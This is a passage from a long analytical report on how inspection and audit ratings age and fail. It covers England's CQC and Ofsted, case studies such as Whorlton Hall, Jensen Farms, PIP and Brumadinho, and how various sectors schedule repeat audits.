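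The CQC has promised to speed up its assessments. Its *Quarterly update* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, reports 5,401 assessments between April 2025 and mid-February 2026 and a target of 9,000 by the end of September 2026. That would be about 6,000 a year, still fewer than in 2023. With roughly 41,000 services to rate, the CQC would need almost seven years to visit each one. Even if it visited them in strict rotation, the average rating would be about three and a half years old, and concentrating on risky services would make the other services' ratings older.

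The regulator has therefore also changed which services it visits and how. In 2021 it had dropped its fixed deadlines for returning to a service. It now gives priority to services with urgent risks, to those still waiting for a first assessment more than a year after they registered, and to those with ratings over six years old. According to The Care Home Environment's *CQC to introduce ‘Return to Good’ assessments for care homes*, it planned to start a shorter kind of assessment in June 2026 for adult care services that look safe on paper. To qualify, a service must:

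- have a good rating on all five of the CQC's main questions, now more than six years old
- have a registered manager
- show no significant risk in the CQC's data
- face no enforcement action

Inspectors then talk to the people who use the service, observe care and check selected records. CQC started a similar programme for low-risk family doctors and other primary care services in March 2026.

The short assessments should reduce the number of very old ratings, but the CQC will rely on its data to identify the safe services, and Ofsted had poor results with such data. Ofsted had checked the 371 exempt schools' data many times without finding enough reason to visit, and 21% turned out to be less than good. In 2018/19, when concerns prompted most visits to exempt schools, 16% of those visited kept the top grade. Three years later, when Ofsted chose schools mainly by how long they had waited,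 17% kept it. The criteria changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but the schools Ofsted had picked out using its data were not obviously worse than those it had overlooked. The CQC's inspectors will at least visit in person, and they can switch to the usual assessment if they find concerns while planning.

### Whether an old grade still predicts anything

A grade that has become inaccurate may still help people choose, as long as places with better grades tend to stay better than the rest. By one comparison, the exempt primary schools' grades had become useless for this purpose. After 13 years, 14% of these schools were outstanding, compared with 15% of all primary schools at their latest inspection, and 21% were less than good, compared with 10% of all primary schools.

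But that comparison is unfair, as Ofsted itself warns. The figures for all schools include many grades from years when the criteria were different, including top grades that exempt schools still held because nobody had inspected them again. It is better to compare schools that had a full inspection in the same year. In 2023/24, the results by previous grade were:

| Previous grade | Full inspections | Outstanding | Good | Lower |
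|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 1,214 | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| Good | 1,670 | 9% | 69% | 22% |
| Requires improvement | 720 | 2% | 77% | 21% |
| Inadequate | 288 | 5% | 70% | 25% |

Schools previously graded outstanding were more than four times as likely as those graded good to get the top grade this time. Below outstanding, the previous grade seems to have made almost no difference. A school previously graded good was about as likely to be less than good now as one previously graded inadequate.

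This is mostly because of how Ofsted chose schools for full inspection. Good schools usually got a short, ungraded visit, and had a full inspection mainly if there was some sign of trouble. About 370 good schools were downgraded in 2023/24, out of almost 4,000 that Ofsted visited, counting ungraded visits. On that basis, roughly 9% of good schools and about 5% of outstanding schools fell, which puts the rates in the expected order: 5%, 9%, 21% and 25%. The first two are slightly too low, because an ungraded visit cannot change a grade and some of those schools will have lost theirs at a later inspection.

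An old grade helps to predict the next one, though the inspectors giving both grades may miss the same problems. Exam results are a more independent check. FFT Education Datalab compared the new grades of the 104 secondary schools with their Progress 8 scores, which measure pupils' progress between the ages of 11 and 16 against that of others who started at the same level. A score of 0.5 means pupils did half a grade better per subject than expected. Of the 26 schools that remained outstanding, 22 scored at least 0.5. Exams were cancelled in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so inspectors had no recent results on which to base their grades.

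The agreement was weaker lower down the scale, where many schools rated "requires improvement" scored as well as those rated "good". The comparison also uses grades that were at most a year old when the results came out. It supports the view that a new "outstanding" grade is informative, but it does not test whether a ten-year-old one is. A parent choosing a secondary school needs a grade that will still be accurate when the child takes exams five years later.

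Inspectors also make explicit forecasts, and these have a mixed record. In 2023/24, Ofsted carried out 555 full inspections of good and outstanding schools where an earlier short visit had raised concerns. Only 26% fell below good. Ofsted suggests that the warning may have prompted the others to improve, but some of the concerns may have been mistaken, and the 26% excludes outstanding schools that dropped to good. In Tes' analysis, fewer than two in five "good and improving" schools went on to get the top grade. Only 6% of previously good schools given a full inspection in 2022/23 got it, so the inspectors' optimism had some predictive value.

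The best guide to how fast a care home's rating loses value is still the American nursing-home model of Gandhi and colleagues, in which nearly all the loss comes in the first year. If English homes behave the same way, a two-year-old rating is already almost as uninformative as a four-year-old one, and the ageing of CQC ratings since 2020 has reduced their value less than it seems.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that part of a home's quality is permanent. The researchers had three years of payroll records, which is long enough to distinguish a good home from one that had a good month, but too short to show what happens when an owner sells or a long-serving manager retires. After ten years, few of the people who earned the original rating may still work there.

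Recent CQC results cannot settle whether services get worse between inspections. Townson found that 24% of the community care ratings published in the past year were below good, twice the share among all such ratings since 2016. But the CQC had prioritised the services it thought most risky. It warns in *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* (2025) that services chosen this way are unlikely to represent their sector, and Townson makes the same reservation.

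### What a study of deterioration would have to hold fixed

To measure deterioration, a regulator would have to revisit a random sample of the places that hold a given rating. It will find too many failures if it chooses by risk, and may find too few if it studies only places that have gone years without causing concern. The time since the last visit should also be assigned at random, with some places waiting one year and others two or four, so that differences between the groups come from the passage of time.

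The criteria and the strictness of inspectors also have to stay the same. If the criteria have changed, inspectors could judge each place under both the old and new rules. Ideally, the people who reinspect a place should not know its earlier rating or how old that rating is, because someone sent to confirm a good rating may look for reasons to keep it.

The study then needs an estimate of how often two inspections disagree when nothing has changed, which it could get by sending a second team to some of the places within days of the first. In the invented example above, 57% of schools would keep the top grade at an immediate second inspection. If 40% of a random group of schools kept it when inspected four years later, only the difference of 17 percentage points would be a sign of decline, not the full 60% that lost the grade. Even that difference would be a net figure, because some schools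 would also improve during those four years.

Finally, it has to be clear what counts as the same organisation. When the exemption began, 2% of schools rated outstanding had been academies or free schools, which are independent of local councils, at their last inspection. By the time it ended, 45% of outstanding schools were academies or free schools. Many were legally new schools that had inherited their grade from the school they replaced. An organisation may also keep its name and rating after a new owner, head teacher or manager has changed nearly everything the rating was based on.

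Such a study is unlikely to use Ofsted grades, because Ofsted stopped giving schools an overall grade in September 2024. The CQC may offer a better opportunity. CQC's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026) describes trials from June to October 2026 in which services that volunteer get a report under a planned new method as well as the standard one. Comparing the two reports would show how much ratings shift when only the method changes. The CQC could then allow for that shift when it revisits services with old ratings, provided the services that volunteered are not unusually well run.

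## Organisations that passed an audit and then failed

Repeat ratings show how many organisations lose a good grade, but they seldom show what went wrong. Courts and official inquiries can sometimes find out, because they can demand records and question witnesses. They have investigated a hospital in England, a melon farm in Colorado, a clothing factory in Karachi, a French maker of breast implants and a Brazilian mining dam. All five had a favourable rating, score or certificate when people came to harm.

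### Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a small private hospital in County Durham for adults with learning disabilities or autism, and the National Health Service (NHS) paid for their care. On 22 May 2019 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of staff taunting and threatening patients. The hospital had a published rating of "good" at the time.

CQC's *Whorlton Hall Quality Report* (2017) describes the visit on 4 and 5 September 2017 that led to that rating. Two inspectors and a specialist nurse watched staff at work and sat in on meetings. They spoke to seven patients and carers, both managers and nine other staff, and read six patients' records. The hospital had only nine patients, so this was a large sample. The team rated the hospital good on all five of the regulator's main questions, and reported that staff were kind and used physical restraint only as a last resort. Providers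 pay fees towards CQC's costs, but they cannot choose their inspectors.

CQC calls that visit routine. Its later history of the hospital, *Cygnet Whorlton Hall* (2019), describes the next two as unannounced. Inspectors came in March 2018 because whistleblowers had raised concerns about staffing, safety and culture. They found two breaches of the regulations, and CQC recorded that managers knew of shifts of up to 24 hours and had no system for assessing the risk. But CQC did not re-rate the hospital, which kept its "good" rating. In July 2018, CQC visited to monitor the use of the Mental Health Act and reported no issues. The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients* reports another visit in April 2019, less than a month before the broadcast.

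The BBC's reporter had worked at the hospital as a carer for 38 days. Nine carers later stood trial. BBC News' *Whorlton Hall* reports that the jury convicted four of them and cleared five, and that the judge gave the four suspended prison sentences in January 2024. One of the four had threatened a patient with violence and goaded him to fight. Another had deliberately snapped balloons in front of a woman who disliked them.

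More than twenty months passed between the "good" inspection and the broadcast, which was plenty of time for the hospital to deteriorate. Cygnet also bought the hospital's previous owner, Danshell, in August 2018 and took over running the hospital in January 2019, so a regulator could easily have blamed the decline on the sale.

Evidence suggests that much of the trouble at Whorlton Hall began in earlier years. In 2015 a CQC inspector, Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, drafted a report that said the hospital required improvement. According to BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse*, he had found too few staff, poor training and failures to follow patients' care plans. The CQC never published his report, and the following year it rated the hospital good. The lawyer David Noble, who reviewed the decision for the regulator, found that one main reason for not publishing was a view that the draft lacked supporting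 evidence. Stanley-Wilkinson replied that nobody had asked him to supply more. The CQC accepts that Noble found the decision not to publish was wrong.

Staff also described a clique that had worked at the hospital for years. Whistleblowers said senior managers twice moved two alleged ringleaders to other services for months at a time between 2014 and 2016. The service reportedly improved while they were away, but they returned both times.

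The best explanation for the culture is therefore that the September 2017 inspection missed it. This is an inference, because the criminal trial dealt with events in 2018 and 2019, and no court has found that staff were abusing patients at the time of the "good" inspection. Some practices may have got worse after that inspection. In 2017, inspectors found that staff assessed a patient's capacity separately for each decision, as they should, but in 2019 inspectors found single assessments covering several decisions. The use of restraint had also increased.

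The "inadequate" rating that followed the broadcast does not help establish when the decline happened. The police investigation prevented inspectors from speaking to patients or seeing all the documents. The CQC had also taken enforcement action, which under its rules limited the overall rating to inadequate.

### What the Murphy reviews recommended

The CQC asked Glynis Murphy, a professor of clinical psychology, whether it could have recognised the abuse sooner. According to the CQC's summary of her first report (CQC, 2020), she found that the CQC had followed its procedures but needed to strengthen them. She recommended better displays of data for inspectors, more weight on the experiences of patients and families, and a better response to allegations and whistleblowing. She also recommended more unannounced visits, including some in the evenings and at weekends.

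In extracts that BBC News published, Murphy wrote that unannounced visits "may have helped", but that it is very hard to detect a small group of staff who set out to mislead inspectors, especially when patients have trouble communicating. Both of the 2018 visits were unannounced, and neither uncovered the abuse.

BBC News counts seven CQC inspections of the hospital between 2015 and 2019, and at least 100 visits by official agencies of all kinds in the year before the abuse came to light, or about two a week. Staff thought the reporter was a colleague, so she saw the abuse that these visitors missed.

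The inspectors might have learned more from the hospital's records by reading them more sceptically. In their 2017 report, they cited the absence of complaints over the previous twelve months as a favourable sign under three of the five questions, but Murphy heard suggestions that staff had pressed residents to withdraw complaints of abuse. The restraint records were less ambiguous. Staff restrained patients 1,348 times in the year before the 2019 inspection, or nearly four times a day, at a hospital that had 13 patients in May 2019. A regulator could collect that figure every month without visiting the hospital.

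In her second report, in December 2020, Murphy proposed that such records should limit a service's rating. According to CQC's summary, she advised it not to rate a service good or outstanding if the service had frequently used restraint, seclusion or segregation, or could not show how it supported people who raised concerns. She also suggested trialling two tools, one to measure a home's culture and the other to measure residents' quality of life. This would shift inspectors' attention away from paperwork, which she thought could look adequate in a service with an unhealthy culture.

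Murphy doubted that inspectors would often witness abuse themselves. Lintern (2020), in *Care watchdog developing plans to use undercover surveillance to identify abuse*, reports her view that the CQC must be ready to use video from providers and families, as in a recent case where an Essex hospital's own cameras had recorded abuse. She thought the regulator should also consider doing its own filming in rare cases where nothing else would keep people safe. The CQC promised to consult providers and people who use services before changing its approach. This was reasonable, because cameras in a hospital also record patients in their most private moments.

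Her review of international research found that much abuse comes to light because victims report it, and some because relatives or staff do, according to a law firm's summary, Mills & Reeve's *CQC inspections and regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2022). But people in such hospitals often have nobody independent to tell. Durham Safeguarding Adults Partnership's *Safeguarding Adults Review on Whorlton Hall* (2022) found that patients rarely had a lasting relationship with a social worker or advocate they trusted. Local councils then had to rely on the hospital for information about allegations against its own staff. Hospitals usually investigated those allegations themselves, and there was no national standard for these investigations.

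Repeated outside enquiries did not solve this problem. The Durham review describes councils telling a provider again and again to do what it should already have been doing, with little lasting effect for patients.

There is some evidence that changing the inspection method worked better. After the CQC revised its approach, the share of inpatient services for people with learning disabilities or autism that it rated inadequate rose from 4% in 2019 to 13% in 2020. The Durham review treats this as a sign that inspectors had become better at identifying poor care. Ordinary deterioration is unlikely to explain a threefold increase in one year. But the CQC suspended routine inspections during 2020, so some of the increase may reflect which hospitals it visited.

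### One nursery and the chain that ran it

In September 2025 serious safeguarding concerns came to light at a nursery run by Bright Horizons, a chain with 247 nurseries. Ofsted's *Bright Horizons regulatory action* reports that the regulator then used a risk assessment to choose 172 of the nurseries for inspections, site visits and discussions with senior leaders, and found breaches of requirements at 69. In June 2026 Ofsted ordered the company to correct all the failures it had found by 1 August.

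Ofsted told parents that most of the chain's nurseries were meeting requirements and that the latest report on their own child's nursery was still the best source of information. The 69 nurseries are 28% of the chain but 40% of those that Ofsted had examined in this programme. The 75 it had not examined were probably safer, because Ofsted had started with the ones that looked riskiest, but parents there had to rely on that risk assessment and an older report.

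Ofsted's *Update on Bright Horizons regulatory action* reports that, after the order, inspectors returned to 68 nurseries and found breaches at 39, or 57%. Ofsted again chose which nurseries to visit by risk, and its inspectors saw measurable progress across the company, so this figure does not mean that the chain had got worse. Inspectors still found significant weaknesses in safeguarding and leadership at some nurseries, and Ofsted issued a second order.

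Ofsted's announcements do not give the nurseries' earlier grades or their dates, so the case cannot show how long a good rating lasted. Most of the grades were probably favourable, since Ofsted's previous system rated 98% of the sector good or better, according to *Martyn Oliver's speech at the National Day Nurseries Association*. Oliver, the chief inspector, gave the figure while introducing a section on making inspection more discerning.

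The best explanation is that the fault lay outside the scope of the inspections. An inspector at one nursery can check whether its staff know how to report a concern, but will struggle to tell whether head office acts on concerns from 247 nurseries. Ofsted's orders were about head office's oversight of its nurseries, and ministers are now reviewing with Ofsted how it regulates chains.

The government is also spending over £8 million a year on 3,000 more unannounced nursery visits and other checks. The Department for Education's *Safer nurseries with 3,000 more surprise Ofsted visits* says this will triple the number of visits made in the year to April 2025, which implies about 1,500 that year. The visits may catch leaders like those Oliver described, who might take children with special needs off site if they knew inspectors were coming. But inspectors on these visits would not examine a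 head office.

### Audits that the company bought

In the four remaining cases, the audited company hired a private auditor or certifier. The first is Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, which commissioned an audit from Primus Labs. On 25 July 2011 an auditor from Primus's subcontractor gave the farm's packing house 96 points out of 100 and the grade "superior". The first person fell ill in the listeria outbreak that followed on 31 July, six days after the audit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention eventually counted 147 people ill and 33 dead.

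Deterioration is unlikely to explain a failure six days after the audit. In September, government inspectors took 39 swabs in the packing house and found listeria on 13. They also found water pooling on the floor and second-hand equipment that was hard to clean. The auditor had seen one of the risks, that the farm added no disinfectant to the water it used to wash the melons, but he still gave the farm the top grade. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in January 2012 that the audit did not hold the farm to the government's voluntary guidance on handling melons.

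This was a false pass, and the audit criteria seem more to blame than any failure by the auditor to notice problems. The farm's two owners pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in 2013 and received probation. Victims' families sued Primus Labs, which disputed liability for their losses.

In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local subcontractor had carried out the inspection. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because the windows were barred and exits were locked.

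Early investigators suspected that an electrical fault caused the fire, but in 2020 a court in Karachi convicted two men of arson after prosecutors argued that the factory's owners had refused to pay extortion money. No auditor could have foreseen arson. But the verdict doesn't explain why so many people died, and escape routes are among the first things a safety audit should cover. Unless someone barred all the windows in those three weeks, the factory was already unsafe when it passed.

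No court has fully tested the legal responsibility of the others involved. RINA denied blame. Survivors and relatives sued KiK, a German retailer that was the factory's main customer, but in 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed the claim because it was filed too late.

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) kept using an unapproved gel in its breast implants through many audits. European law required PIP to hire an approved certifier before it could sell the implants, and it chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the facts before the Court of Justice of the European Union in a 2017 case, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between November 1998 and January 2008, all announced in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or test the implants. In March 2010 French government inspectors discovered the gel, a cheap industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women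 around the world had received PIP implants.

PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden the evidence from the certifier before its visits, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013. The visits were also too narrow, because they did not cover the purchase records that would have shown how little approved gel the company was buying.

The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts have disagreed about what that meant for TÜV Rheinland, which says that PIP deceived it too. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the certifier in 2015, but one in Paris found it negligent in 2021. The European Union has since tightened its rules on auditing device manufacturers.

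The auditors of the dam at Brumadinho in Brazil had much better information. The dam held back waste from an iron mine owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. In September 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, another German certifier, declared the dam stable. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people.

A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, and a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. For the sudden loss of strength that later destroyed the dam, TÜV SÜD's consultants had calculated a factor of 1.09, below the minimum of 1.3 that specialists had recommended. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another firm had refused to certify the dam earlier that year, and Vale had replaced that firm. In emails that investigators later released, a TÜV SÜD engineer worried that the dam would not pass and that Vale would press the consultants to sign.

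In January 2020 prosecutors charged the two companies and 16 people from them. Both companies have contested their liability. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million without admitting or denying the claims.

The dam's safety margin was already thin when the consultants signed, so even slight deterioration could make it fail. A panel of engineers that Vale commissioned found no visible warning of the collapse in the monitoring data. Later inspections for cracks or bulges might well have found nothing, although the calculation had already shown the danger.

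### Reasoning from failures alone

These cases do not show how often audited organisations fail, because they could have come from a thousand audits or a million. They are known because people died or suffered, and nobody holds an inquiry into an organisation that passes an audit and stays safe.

Counting how many disasters followed a passed audit would be misleading, even with a complete list of disasters. For example, if 1,000 nurseries matched Oliver's 98%, 980 would have a good rating. If 1% of those and 10% of the other 20 had a serious failure in a year, about ten failures would happen at well-rated nurseries and two at the rest. More than four in five failures would then follow a good rating, even though well-rated nurseries had a tenth of the risk. Judging the rating requires knowing how many well-rated nurseries had no failure, and inquiries do not collect that number.

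Earlier warnings also look clearer after a failure than they were at the time. Stanley-Wilkinson's draft report now reads like a prediction, but the CQC must receive many critical drafts about hospitals that never have a scandal. An inquiry that works backwards from the abuse will find the warnings that came true and has no reason to look for the others.

The cases can still refute a general claim. Anyone who believes that a recent pass rules out grave danger has to explain Jensen Farms, where the gap was six days. They can also show how a pass went wrong, and so which remedies could have worked:

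| Organisation | Time from favourable result to harm or exposure | Who chose the auditor | What would probably have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whorlton Hall | 20 months, with several visits in between | Public regulator | Restraint records, confidential talks with patients and staff, cameras |
| Jensen Farms | 6 days | The farm | Swabs for listeria, or criteria that required disinfectant |
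| Ali Enterprises | About 3 weeks | The factory | A competent check of exits and windows |
| PIP | Years of repeated visits | The manufacturer | Purchase records and tests of the implants |
| Brumadinho | 4 months | The mine's owner | A minimum safety margin that the auditor could not waive |

More frequent audits would probably not have prevented any of these five failures if the auditors had repeated the same examination. Auditors visiting Jensen Farms every week would have kept giving high marks to a packing house without disinfectant. A more independent auditor using the same checklist might not have helped there either. At Brumadinho, independence probably mattered most, because the consultants had the worrying figure and the client could replace them. The Gujarat trial supports that reading, since auditors reported pollution much more honestly when the plant neither chose nor paid them.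 But Whorlton Hall's inspectors worked for a public regulator and still missed the abuse.

Well-known cases can't show that the interval between audits rarely matters, because they will tend to be false passes. A disaster three weeks after a certificate causes more scandal than one six years after a rating, which looks like ordinary neglect. Gradual declines at care homes that nobody has visited since 2020 are also less likely to attract a film crew or a parliamentary inquiry. In two of the cases here, extra visits found real faults. Whorlton Hall's 24-hour shifts came to light only six months after its "good" rating, and Ofsted found breaches at 69 nurseries within a year of the first alarm. In both cases, inspectors visited because someone had raised a concern, not because a visit was due.

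## How established industries schedule repeat audits

In industries with a long history of audits, the rules usually provide for extra visits after an alarm, like those to Whorlton Hall and the Bright Horizons nurseries. They also set a date by which auditors must return even if nobody has complained.

Certifiers of management systems, such as a company's system for quality or information security, follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs the private certifiers of medical devices. The EU's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. American employers with such substances follow a process-safety standard in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

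The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets how often the PCAOB inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees American nuclear plants. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. In England, the government decided in 2025 to shorten the maximum interval between nursery inspections from six years to four, starting in April 2026, and to have Ofsted visit new nurseries within 18 months of opening.

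| Sector | Maximum interval | Announced? | What triggers an extra visit | Who pays | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO management systems | 3 years for full recertification, with a surveillance audit each calendar year between | Usually | Complaints, major changes, a suspension | Audited organisation | Expires after 3 years; certifier can suspend, withdraw or narrow it |
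| EU medical devices | 12 months, plus an unannounced audit at least every 5 years | Some are, some are not | Substantial changes, reported incidents | Manufacturer | Lasts up to 5 years; certifier can suspend, withdraw or restrict it |
| EU major-hazard sites | 1 year (upper tier) or 3 years (lower tier), unless the authority schedules by hazard | Left to each country | Serious complaints, accidents, near misses, breaches | Left to each country | No certificate; authority can stop operations |
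| US process safety | 3 years | Employer sets the date | No extra audit, but the employer must start investigating an incident within 48 hours | Employer | Employer certifies its own evaluation |
| US accounting firms | 1 year for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, otherwise 3 years | Usually | PCAOB can order a special inspection | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | Registration continues unless the PCAOB suspends or revokes it |
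| US nuclear plants | Inspectors based on site | Resident inspectors need give no notice | Significant events, poor results | Operator, through fees | Licence continues; regulator can order a shutdown |
| Large platforms in the EU | 1 year | Yes | European Commission can investigate | Platform | No certificate; the published opinion can be negative |
| English nurseries | 4 years | Usually at short notice, sometimes none | Concerns about children's safety or care | Mostly government, with a fee from the nursery | Registration continues; Ofsted can suspend or cancel it |

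### A fixed limit on the interval

A maximum interval between audits limits how old a finding can become. It also obliges auditors to return to organisations that look safe, which a busy regulator would otherwise leave until last. Inspectors must visit American nursing homes at least every 15 months, for example, whereas the CQC dropped its fixed deadlines in 2021.

ISO certifiers must carry out a surveillance audit "at least once a calendar year", except in recertification years, according to the standard as quoted by IAF, the International Accreditation Forum. This rule allows nearly two years between audits if the auditor comes in January one year and December the next. Only the first surveillance audit has a stricter limit, twelve months from the decision to certify. *ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3*, an answer from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies,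 deals with a recertification that slipped from 1 December to 15 January, a six-week delay that left a whole calendar year without an audit.

A surveillance audit is a lighter check between full audits. Some certifiers had planned to read only the documents of lift-maintenance companies at the first surveillance audit and check the maintenance work later. European Accreditation (2022) pointed out that every surveillance audit must include "continuing operational control". Without that requirement, a company could be audited every year and still go two years before anyone checked how it repaired lifts.

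### Letting risk set the frequency

Under Seveso III, the authority can replace the one-year and three-year limits with a programme based on a systematic appraisal of each site's hazards. That appraisal must cover at least the site's potential effect on people and the environment and its record of compliance. In the square-root formula for the cheapest interval, the potential effect corresponds to the harm from an undetected failure, and the compliance record is a rough guide to the deterioration rate. The European Union requires inspectors to consider both, whereas the risk score for American drug plants leaves out the harm to patients.

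Many countries use this exception to schedule some inspections by hazard. There were 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, about 43% of them upper-tier, according to the European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Between 2019 and 2022, authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year and the rest, roughly 1,700 sites, less often, on a schedule based on hazard. They inspected 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years. The Commission expects scheduling by hazard to be at least as effective as fixed intervals, but its figures only cover how often sites were inspected, not whether the less frequent inspections found problems in time.

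Inspecting a site less often because of its good record can keep that record good, since inspectors have fewer chances to find problems. England's exempt schools are an extreme example. A site's record also depends on how hard earlier inspectors looked, so a false pass can lengthen the interval at a site that needs inspecting sooner. A maximum interval for every site, even a long one, would limit how long a false pass could delay the next inspection.

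Targeting can still make a limited number of inspections much more useful. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the lottery in which OSHA chose dangerous workplaces to inspect. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. That is well above the 4% in the earlier summary of the lottery, so the estimate evidently depends on the method.

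The three researchers then trained a statistical model to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA would have prevented more than twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to those workplaces. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. This helps regulators, because injuries are much easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

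The result comes from a simulation based on past data, and employers might behave differently under the new rule. Employers record the injuries themselves, so a company that knew how OSHA chose its targets would have a reason to record fewer. Serious injuries are also common enough to predict, unlike an explosion that a plant might suffer once in fifty years. The researchers could measure the effect of inspections only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random, so a regulator that targeted every inspection would gradually lose the data it needed to check whether its targeting works.

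### Random visits before the deadline

Device certifiers audit each manufacturer at least every twelve months. They must also visit unannounced and at random at least once every five years, under a plan they keep from the company. Before the regulation required surprise visits, a 2013 recommendation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, had asked certifiers to add them to "verify the day-to-day compliance" of manufacturers.

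The European Union has changed what auditors check as well as when they visit. At an unannounced audit, certifiers must test a sample of devices or of the manufacturing process, or take devices from the market. For the highest-risk devices, surveillance also includes, where appropriate, checking that the materials a company bought match the number of devices it finished. PIP's certifier visited for years without ever making that comparison.

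If certifiers make only the minimum of one surprise visit every five years, manufacturers can partly predict when it will come. Suppose a certifier picks one date at random in each five-year period. A manufacturer has a 20% chance of a visit in the first year, but if none has come after four years, a visit in the fifth is certain. A manufacturer visited in the first year can expect no other surprise visit for at least four years. The same predictability lets nursing homes cut their staff after an inspection.

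A certifier could reduce it by visiting at a constant random rate and using the five-year limit only as a backstop. At an average of one visit every two and a half years, about 14% of manufacturers would reach the limit without a visit. This schedule would require more than twice as many surprise audits as the legal minimum.

The EU may go the other way. Under a proposal of December 2025, certifiers would make unannounced visits only "for-cause", carry out surveillance audits less often and do more of them remotely, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). For-cause visits are probably more likely to find problems. But a company that hides its faults well would give certifiers no cause to visit unannounced, so it could be fairly confident of getting notice before every visit. The Danish hospital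 trial supports the proposal only weakly, because it did not test how the possibility of a surprise visit changes behaviour on other days.

### Visits that an event sets off

A sign that something has gone wrong can trigger a review. Seveso inspectors must investigate serious complaints, accidents, near misses and breaches "as soon as possible". Near misses are a sensible trigger because they are more common than accidents and nobody has yet been hurt. When an incident involving a medical device is reported, the certifier must decide whether to carry out an unannounced audit, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy.

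A change to something the auditors examined can also lead to a review. A device manufacturer must tell its certifier about any plan for a substantial change to its quality system or range of devices. The certifier then decides whether it needs another audit before approving the change. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) gives certifiers up to 30 days to review the plan, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to update the certificate, for a total of up to 140 days, not counting pauses while the manufacturer answers questions. That wait is tolerable for a new factory line but would be slow for a company that changes its product every week.

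Both triggers depend on somebody reporting the event. The manufacturer decides whether a change is substantial enough to report, and may prefer to think that it is not. Complaints from workers and neighbours are a useful check because they do not pass through management. A fixed date is a cruder trigger than an event, but it does not depend on anyone's report.

Regulators also have to decide how bad an event must be to require an outside audit. The American EPA's programme for preventing chemical accidents requires a compliance audit at least every three years, according to the EPA's *How often must compliance audits be performed?*. In 2024 the agency decided to require an outside auditor after one reportable accident, with compliance from May 2027. In February 2026 it proposed requiring one only after two accidents within five years. JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical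 Safety Requirements* reports that the agency put forward two alternatives for these audits. The rule was still a proposal on 7 August 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

A rule that requires an outside audit only after two accidents in five years would miss most plants that have an accident. The programme recorded 81 accidents at 11,510 registered facilities in 2023. If accidents struck at random at that rate, about 400 facilities would have at least one in five years, but only about seven would have two or more. Real accidents cluster at large or badly run sites, so more than seven would qualify for the audit, but still a minority of those that had an accident.

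The EPA argues that it lacks data showing that outside audits prevent accidents, which is fair. It also argues that many plants must have good prevention programmes because accidents had already fallen from 147 in 2014. But that fall is little evidence for or against the audits, because it happened before any plant had to comply with the 2024 rule.

### Following up, suspending and letting a certificate expire

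An audit finding makes a site safer only if someone acts on it. Seveso inspectors must tell the operator their conclusions and what it has to do within four months. If they found an important breach, they must inspect again within six months. An American employer under the process-safety standard must document that it has corrected each deficiency, but no outsider has to return to check. The employer keeps only its two most recent audit reports, so an inspector checking for a recurring fault could see about six years of records.

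Publishing audit findings can take the place of a return visit. When the PCAOB criticises an accounting firm's quality control system, it keeps the criticism private for twelve months, then publishes it if the firm has not dealt with it. Platforms that get less than a clean audit under the Digital Services Act have a month to say what they will do about the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. They later publish the audit and their response.

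Certifiers can also act on the certificate. ISO's (2024) standard for certifiers of information-security systems provides for special audits and for suspending, withdrawing or narrowing a certificate. If a sampled device does not match its approved design, device certifiers must suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate, or impose restrictions. Narrowing helps when a fault affects one factory or product, because a certifier who can only withdraw the whole certificate may be reluctant to act.

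An expiry date gives an organisation a reason to press for its next audit and shows the public when to stop relying on the last one. A company whose certificate is about to expire has to get an auditor in. An English care home with an old "good" rating, which has no expiry date, loses nothing if the inspectors are three years late, and may welcome the delay.

European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) reports that some ISO certifiers issued certificates for one year at a time to make sure that clients paid for the next audit and did not misuse a three-year certificate. The association ruled that the certificate must show the end of the three-year cycle, though certifiers can add that it depends on yearly surveillance. A reader who sees only the expiry date may therefore not realise that a company skipped last year's audit.

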